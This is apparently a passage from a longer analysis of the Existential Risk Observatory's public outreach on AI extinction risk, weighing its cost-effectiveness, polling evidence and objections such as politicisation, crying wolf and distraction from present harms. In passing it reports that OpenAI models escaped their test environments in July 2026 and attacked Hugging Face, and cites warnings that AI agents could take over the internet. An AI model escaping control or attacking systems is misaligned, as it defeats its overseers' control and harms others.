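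Barten also put the Observatory's cost-effectiveness at 254 minutes of reading per dollar, assuming that people spend 57 seconds on a short article and 123 seconds on a long one. The unit comes from a debate about video, in which Abramovitch and Austin (2025), in *How cost-effective are AI safety YouTubers?*, multiplied the minutes viewers spent on each channel by scores for the quality of the audience, the fidelity of the message and its agreement with the evaluator's values, then divided by the cost. Good channels scored 150 to 300 adjusted minutes per dollar, while paying people the average world income to watch would buy about 10 unadjusted minutes per dollar. The Observatory's 254 looks competitive, but the comparison is loose because Barten did not adjust the figure for quality.

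His numbers also imply a cost of 2 to 4 cents per lasting conversion. At those reading times, eight million people would read for a total of 8 to 17 million minutes, which at 254 minutes per dollar would cost roughly $30,000 to $66,000, divided among 1.8 million conversions. Coppock and his co-authors estimated 50 cents to $3 per mind changed. An organisation could spend less than that by having large magazines publish its articles for free, but a gap this wide probably means that many of the 8 million never saw the article.

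The video estimates are just as fragile. Michaël Trazzi, one of the creators in the ranking, replied with corrected figures that raised his score from 18 to 389. Another creator, Drew Spartz, objected that what matters is "not awareness but what people actually do as a result". The EA Forum post *Rethinking the impact of AI safety videos* makes the same criticism of counting minutes. The criticism also applies to counting conversions.

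### From awareness to political pressure

One LessWrong reader thought that if a quarter of Americans list AI among the top three causes of extinction, a campaign to raise awareness has nearly achieved its goal. Barten disagrees because his goal is regulation. He wrote in December 2025 that "we're not there yet", since majority support for rules aimed specifically at preventing extinction, rather than job losses, was still unlikely.

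People can support strict rules without being aware in the Observatory's sense. According to PauseAI's list, the Observatory found that American support for a government-imposed pause rose from 56 to 66 percent while awareness rose from 7 to 15 percent. Those totals probably include people who answered "Maybe", but even so, most supporters cannot have named AI. These supporters may not see AI as a priority. Trippenbach and colleagues report that about 60 percent of people in various polls are concerned about losing control of AI, while the public ranks AI below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment. They argue that when the public gives an issue low priority, politicians and lobbyists decide it largely among themselves. The Observatory's question cannot measure priority, because it asks people to compare AI only with other ways humanity could end, and a voter who puts AI first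 among those may still never think about it at an election.

Johanna's dissertation provides the best evidence that learning about the danger changes what people want from government. The experiment's fearful article covered only the risks, not efforts to reduce them, so its readers' greater support for a federal regulator probably did not come from a policy recommendation, as it could have in the Observatory's surveys. Support was highest among readers of the hopeful article, although the differences between the three articles were not statistically significant. Johanna's analysis suggests that those readers found the article more credible and were more confident that regulation would work. This favours Barten's practice of pairing a warning with a concrete proposal such as the treaty.

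The effect on intended action was weaker. Readers of the fearful and the hopeful article were somewhat more likely than the control group to say they would look for more information or start a conversation about AI risk in the next six months. Johanna did not check whether anyone carried out these intentions.

Trippenbach and colleagues think that harms that affect people's everyday lives mobilise them better than extinction does. In October 2025, they tested 18 messages, three on each of six themes, on 1,063 Americans to find out which would make people most likely to sign a petition or contact a representative. In each of 15 rounds, participants saw four messages and chose the most and the least compelling. Messages about jobs ranked first, followed by those about children. Existential risk ranked last overall, and last or second to last in most demographic groups. Its best result was fourth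 place, among people aged 18 to 24.

The method measures only which messages people prefer, so it cannot show how many people any message would persuade or move to act. Three messages are also a small sample of what could be said about a theme, and one badly received line about an AI therapist pulled down the average for mental health. In focus groups, people who cared deeply about jobs rarely connected the threat to politics, because they thought it was up to them to retrain. The winning theme may therefore be better at getting attention than at getting people to write to Congress.

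The larger disagreement is about what a campaign on jobs and children would achieve. Trippenbach and colleagues hope that anger over chatbots and teenage suicide could lead to safety testing before release, independent audits and liability for developers, and that governments could then use the same rules against catastrophic risks. They admit that the anger might lead only to age limits for chatbots. Audits and tests would help Barten's treaty, but its central provision requires states to halt the training of dangerous models. A voter worried about unemployment might be satisfied with retraining schemes or a tax on automation, so that provision probably depends on some people caring about losing control of AI.

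Trippenbach and colleagues discuss a precedent for that kind of concern. *The Day After*, a 1983 television film, helped to mobilise the public against nuclear war, which was also an existential danger. But they argue that nuclear war was not abstract to people who knew of Hiroshima or remembered bombed cities. By the same reasoning, their result may already be out of date, because they ran their test before the incidents of summer 2026 gave people a real example of AI escaping control.

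### The hope for a tipping point

Barten has suggested that awareness might not need to reach a majority. In a comment on another group's survey, he wrote that research on other subjects puts a tipping point between 10 and 25 percent awareness, and wondered whether the same would be true of AI.

He did not name the research, but the range matches two well-known results. In a computer model published in 2011 by researchers at Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute, a minority opinion spread quickly to everyone once about 10 percent of people held it and refused to give it up. In an experiment led by Damon Centola and published in 2018, small online groups agreed on a name for a pictured face, then tended to switch to a new name when about a quarter of their members kept insisting on it.

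Both results are about committed people, who push one view at every opportunity and never yield. Someone who lists AI third on a paid survey has not shown that kind of commitment. The participants in Centola's experiment also had no stake in which name won, whereas AI companies have a large stake in regulation. Trippenbach and colleagues note that the industry has begun to fund political groups that help elect opponents of regulation. Nobody has measured what proportion of aware people are committed, but if it were one in ten, 34 percent awareness would mean a committed minority of about 3 percent, well below either threshold.

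The awareness series does not settle the matter either. Awareness passed 10 percent by April 2023 and then barely grew for a year. It was rising quickly when it passed 25 percent in 2026, as would be expected if there were a tipping point, but Barten himself attributes that rise to events. To test his idea, the Observatory could ask the people who name AI whether they have ever written to a politician, joined a group or changed their vote because of it.

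## The reasons for caution and the replies to them

Outreach could do harm even if it works as well as Barten hopes. Effective altruism has no official position on his fourth premise, that responsible communication does little harm. One LessWrong user summed up the movement's consensus as a fear that blunt talk about AI risk would cause "social havoc". Those who urged caution were usually more specific, and they feared different things.

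### Attracting builders

Tamsin Leake, co-founder and head of research at the AI alignment group Orthogonal, suspects that publicity about AI does more harm than good. Some people who learn that AI is powerful will fear it, and others will try to build it. Leake thinks the second reaction matters more, because a single capable builder could kill everyone, while the frightened people would have to stop every builder. Without publicity, most people who know that AI is powerful will have worked it out for themselves, and Leake expects them to be more careful. Leake added "not sure!" to the claim and was writing about AI publicity in general, not about the Observatory.

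In 2021 Barten, writing as Otto, described three precautions against information hazards. The Observatory had asked researchers at leading existential risk organisations for feedback. It would follow the content and style of those organisations' existing publications. It would leave out technical details and point instead to a weakness that someone should fix.

The last precaution makes sense for biology, where the dangerous information is a recipe. It does not answer Leake, because the news that AI could become immensely powerful attracts builders, and nobody can warn that AI may overpower humanity without passing on that news. The other two precautions help only if the organisations that Barten consulted and imitated had thought about this problem. One LessWrong user who wanted to inform the public even saw the extra interest in AI as a benefit, since it might make up for any delay that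 regulation caused.

A better answer is that the Observatory could not have kept AI's power secret. Leake himself complains mainly about OpenAI, which turned its models into a popular product and set off a public frenzy. Governments have since reacted much as Leake feared. According to RTL Today's *'I am the hoax buster': Trump rejects AI danger warnings* (2026), China's minister of state security, Chen Yixin, wrote in September 2026 that AI endangered his country's security and was now "the main battleground for global technological competition". He pointed to the hacking abilities of two American models, so he had learned of AI's power from the products. The Observatory's share of the blame for any race is probably tiny. Leake's reasoning would matter more for a danger that few people have heard of, and the Observatory was founded to publicise existential risks of every kind.

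### Alienating AI researchers

Barten met this objection before he founded the Observatory. In 2020 he proposed on LessWrong that governments should postpone AGI until it was safe, and discussed the idea with Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario of rapid AI progress. He set out both sides of the discussion in *Should we postpone AGI until we reach safety?*. Kokotajlo feared that calls for a delay would turn AI researchers against the people working on safety, who needed the researchers' help. He also thought that useful regulation would be hard to get and could backfire. If hardware kept improving while AGI research stood still, developers would have far more computing power once they resumed, and progress might then be dangerously fast.

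Barten replied that a separate group could do the campaigning and talk about existential risk in general, to avoid being associated with AI safety research. He also expected the threat of postponement to make companies and universities spend more on safety, which would outweigh some ill will. Kokotajlo said that evidence for this, such as research on how people in the field would respond, could change his mind. The Observatory has surveyed the general public, so its surveys don't provide that evidence.

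One commenter objected that a separate campaign group would expose safety researchers to backlash if it worked closely with them, and would be more likely to ask for the wrong rules if it didn't. Barten answered that engineers become worse judges of a technology's risks when they are close to it, and suggested an independent public body like the Dutch environmental planning agency. His later treaty gives that role to the AI Safety Institutes. The Observatory has taken money from funders of AI safety research and invited prominent AI researchers to its events, so an irritated developer would have little reason to treat it as unrelated to safety researchers.

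The rift that Kokotajlo feared has not made talk of a slowdown taboo. ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'* (2026) reports that in September 2026 Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, published an essay calling for slower development, and that OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed. Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, thought the alarm was excessive. Chief executives are not a fair sample of AI researchers, and Amodei was reacting to what AI systems had recently done, so campaigners can't claim much credit. But it is hard to argue that years of public warnings had made the subject impossible to raise inside the industry.

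### Turning AI into a party issue

Another LessWrong user asked why the public could not learn about AI risk as it had learned about climate change. Someone replied that the climate precedent was what worried people, because once one side in American politics had adopted the issue, about half of the country's politicians more or less had to oppose acting on it. If that is right, outreach becomes more dangerous as it succeeds, since parties compete over issues that voters have noticed.

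American voters had not split in this way by June 2026. 600 WREC's *Bipartisan Support For Tighter AI Regulation* describes a poll of 1,007 likely voters by the Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute, a think tank that favours regulation. In the poll, 68 percent wanted the government to review the most advanced models before their release, including 76 percent of Democrats, 64 percent of Republicans and 63 percent of independents. If each group made up about a third of the sample, the 12-point gap between the two parties has a margin of error of about 7 points. Democrats and Republicans are much further apart on climate change. Republicans had been more sceptical of regulating AI in the past, so the parties had moved closer together while awareness was rising.

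On 14 September the Republican president, Donald Trump, made the comparison himself, calling the fear of AI destroying humanity a hoax and likening it to "the Global Warming Scam", as RTL Today reports. He added that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. His position varied, though. A day earlier, Duster (2026) had reported in *Trump warns against slowing down AI* that Trump was not against some guardrails. In November he said that he didn't mind them and was open to working on them with Democrats, as long as the guardrails did not leave the United States far behind China, according to Reuters' *Trump says AI risks can be managed, signals openness to guardrails* (2026).

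The party's leader has changed his mind too often to give it a consistent position. Still, his posts came three months after the poll, and only a newer poll could show whether Republican voters followed him. He targeted the heads of AI companies and the opponents of data centres. The electricity use of data centres had become a major issue in the midterm elections, and two prominent left-wing politicians, Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez and Bernie Sanders, had already proposed halting their construction until safety measures were in place. If AI does become a party issue, disputes over electricity may contribute more than articles about extinction.

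### Crying wolf

In June 2023, shortly after hundreds of experts signed the statement on extinction risk, the Cambridge existential risk researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh worried on the EA Forum that the warnings might have been "too successful too soon". He thought that AI capable of causing extinction was probably more than ten years away, and perhaps more than 20 or 30, but the public was hearing more urgent estimates, such as 5 to 20 years from the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton.

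Ó hÉigeartaigh imagined reaching 2028 without a catastrophe. People would have enjoyed the benefits of AI and seen some of its lesser harms, and the alarm of 2023 would look as foolish as *The Limits to Growth*, a 1972 report that warned of economic and ecological collapse. Politicians who had spoken up would be embarrassed, and it would be harder to get anyone to act just as the real danger approached. He wanted campaigners to admit that nobody knew when the danger would arrive, and to cooperate with researchers studying present harms, who would probably look right in five years. He did not conclude that the outreach had been a mistake.

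One commenter replied that AI would keep doing impressive things even if the danger was decades away, so the warnings would not seem like false alarms. Ó hÉigeartaigh called this "plausible-to-likely" and a strong counterargument. A less hopeful commenter argued that impressive products that had hurt nobody would make the public less willing to believe in the risk, and that anger over lost jobs or misinformation might lead to limits on how companies use AI while research on more powerful systems continued.

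AI has advanced much faster than Ó hÉigeartaigh's scenario assumed. The OpenAI models that escaped their test environments in July 2026 together attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models and code. Amodei's essay cited this attack and AI's growing ability to build its own successors. After that, the warnings of 2023 seem very unlikely to look silly by 2028, although the danger of extinction may still be further off.

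Forecasts with dates remain risky. Amodei wrote that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the entire internet. If nothing like that has happened by September 2027, opponents of regulation will quote him. Barten's proposed treaty is less exposed to this problem because its halt on training has no date.

### Journalists

An EA Forum commenter explained that people in effective altruism had generally avoided the media because journalists might misunderstand them, fit them into a ready-made story or pick unflattering quotes. The commenter thought op-eds mostly solved this problem, since the campaigner writes the text. The remaining danger was that "existential risk" would become a buzzword attached to unrelated proposals, though a couple of articles were unlikely to cause that.

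The Observatory agreed about op-eds and added that it had seen a few dozen mainstream articles by other people, more than 90 percent of which were free of such faults. This was its own judgement, made when few journalists covered the subject. By mid-2023 some of the coverage was hostile. *Big bang, low bar*, a paper on how the public debate handles risk, discusses a *Washington Post* article about students at elite universities who had become "fixated on the AI apocalypse". The article called the danger purely hypothetical and quoted critics who said the movement was closer to a religion than to research.

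An op-ed protects its author from misquotation but not from a story like that one. Barten's strategy also depends on informing columnists and reporters, whose writing he doesn't control. But in 2022 he found that the attention his op-eds had attracted by then was generally constructive.

### Distress

A LessWrong user who was planning a similar campaign told Barten that its success should not mean that more people "have a new nightmare to stress them out". Barten thought some distress was unavoidable. He had learned about existential risk at a talk by the philosopher Anders Sandberg. The knowledge had troubled him at times, but it had also led him to work he found meaningful, and he had never regretted having it. He said nobody he knew wished they had not heard about climate change in the 1990s. He argued that people can handle their emotions and have a right to know, so others should not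 decide for them what is good or bad to be aware of.

Barten's experience is weak evidence about other people, since someone who founds an organisation to fight a danger is unusually good at turning worry into work. The argument from rights is stronger because it holds even if the news makes people unhappy. It shows that nobody should hide the danger from people who ask about it. Campaigners need a further reason to seek out people who have not asked, such as the hope that those people will help.

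The Observatory could have measured distress in its media surveys. It asked participants how concerned they were, but it counted a rise in concern as a success, and its scale does not show whether a concerned participant now wants regulation or is too distressed to sleep.

Trippenbach and colleagues expect a different reaction. They rely on terror management theory, a psychological theory that people reminded of death protect themselves by playing down or rejecting the message. They suggest that people in AI safety are unusual in being able to think about extinction and stay effective. If so, frightening articles would mostly be ineffective with the public rather than harmful to it. The theory is doubtful, however. Many Labs 4, a large replication project, failed to reproduce one of its best-known effects, and in Johanna's experiment the fearful article did make readers more worried about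 AI.

### Crowding out present harms

One objection, mostly from outside effective altruism, is that attention is limited, so a public that worries about extinction will care less about biased algorithms or misinformation. Some critics add that this would suit the technology companies. An editorial in *Nature* in June 2023 told people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today", and called talk of existential risk fearmongering.

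Hoes and Gilardi designed their three experiments to test this idea. Participants read headlines about extinction, present harms or AI's benefits, while a control group read none. They had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of *The New York Times* so that the groups' headlines would differ in topic but not tone. Participants then rated whether AI could cause various harms, how likely these were in the next ten years and how great their impact would be. If news about extinction distracts people from present harms, those who read it should rate these harms lower than the control group does.

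| Rating of present harms | Study | Scale | Effect of extinction headlines | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | 1 (3,000 people) | 1–5 | +0.18 | Below 0.01 |
| Capability | 3 (4,800 people) | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Capability | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood | 2 (3,000 people) | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
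| Impact | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The p-value is the probability of a result at least this large if the headlines had no effect, and the adjustment accounts for the number of hypotheses tested. Researchers usually want it below 0.05. Only the first result meets that threshold, and it goes against the distraction theory, since people who had read about extinction thought AI more capable of causing present harms. The fall of 0.42 in the impact rating just misses the threshold and deserves some attention, but it did not appear again in the larger third study. In every group of that study, participants rated present harms as more likely than existential ones.

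The experiments show that people can worry about both kinds of harm, at least in the first few minutes after reading five headlines. Governments and funders may behave differently, because an official who spends a month on an extinction treaty cannot spend that month on biased hiring software. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of how people come to see AI systems as human, treats the experiments as evidence against distraction in individuals but leaves open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

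### What Barten could have noticed in 2021

Otto reported finding no significant harm in social media responses, but he did not say how many he had looked at or what would have counted as harm. Such a check would miss slow changes like politicisation. It would also miss a reader who gave up hope and posted nothing, an AI researcher who became less willing to cooperate, and an investor who decided to fund powerful AI after reading about it. If articles about extinction crowd out other topics, social media responses would not show the loss, because newspapers never printed the displaced articles.

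Rare harms are also hard to find this way. Reading 300 responses and finding no harm rules out, with 95 percent confidence, only harms that appear in more than about 1 percent of responses. That may be enough to detect panic, but it could easily miss the single builder Leake worries about.

### From whether to how

Some of the movement's organisations did turn to the public after 2023. The clearest case is Nate Soares's Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which published its communications strategy in 2024. *MIRI's communications strategy, with the public and with us*, a LessWrong post, describes the strategy as an attempt to stop AGI research entirely, by people who know they will probably fail. The post's writer found this baffling at first, and wished MIRI would put more effort into communicating with other alignment researchers.

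Funders were more cautious. The Long-Term Future Fund's two grants for videos totaled about $181,000. This is more than seven times its grant to the Observatory, but still a small sum for reaching a mass audience.

By 2025 the disagreement was more about what to tell the public than about whether to address it. Trippenbach and colleagues say the evidence shows that people should try to engage the public in the risks of AI, but they object to the message. They single out the slogan "if anyone builds it, everyone dies", the title of the book that Soares co-wrote, as one that most people are likely to dismiss after it catches their attention.
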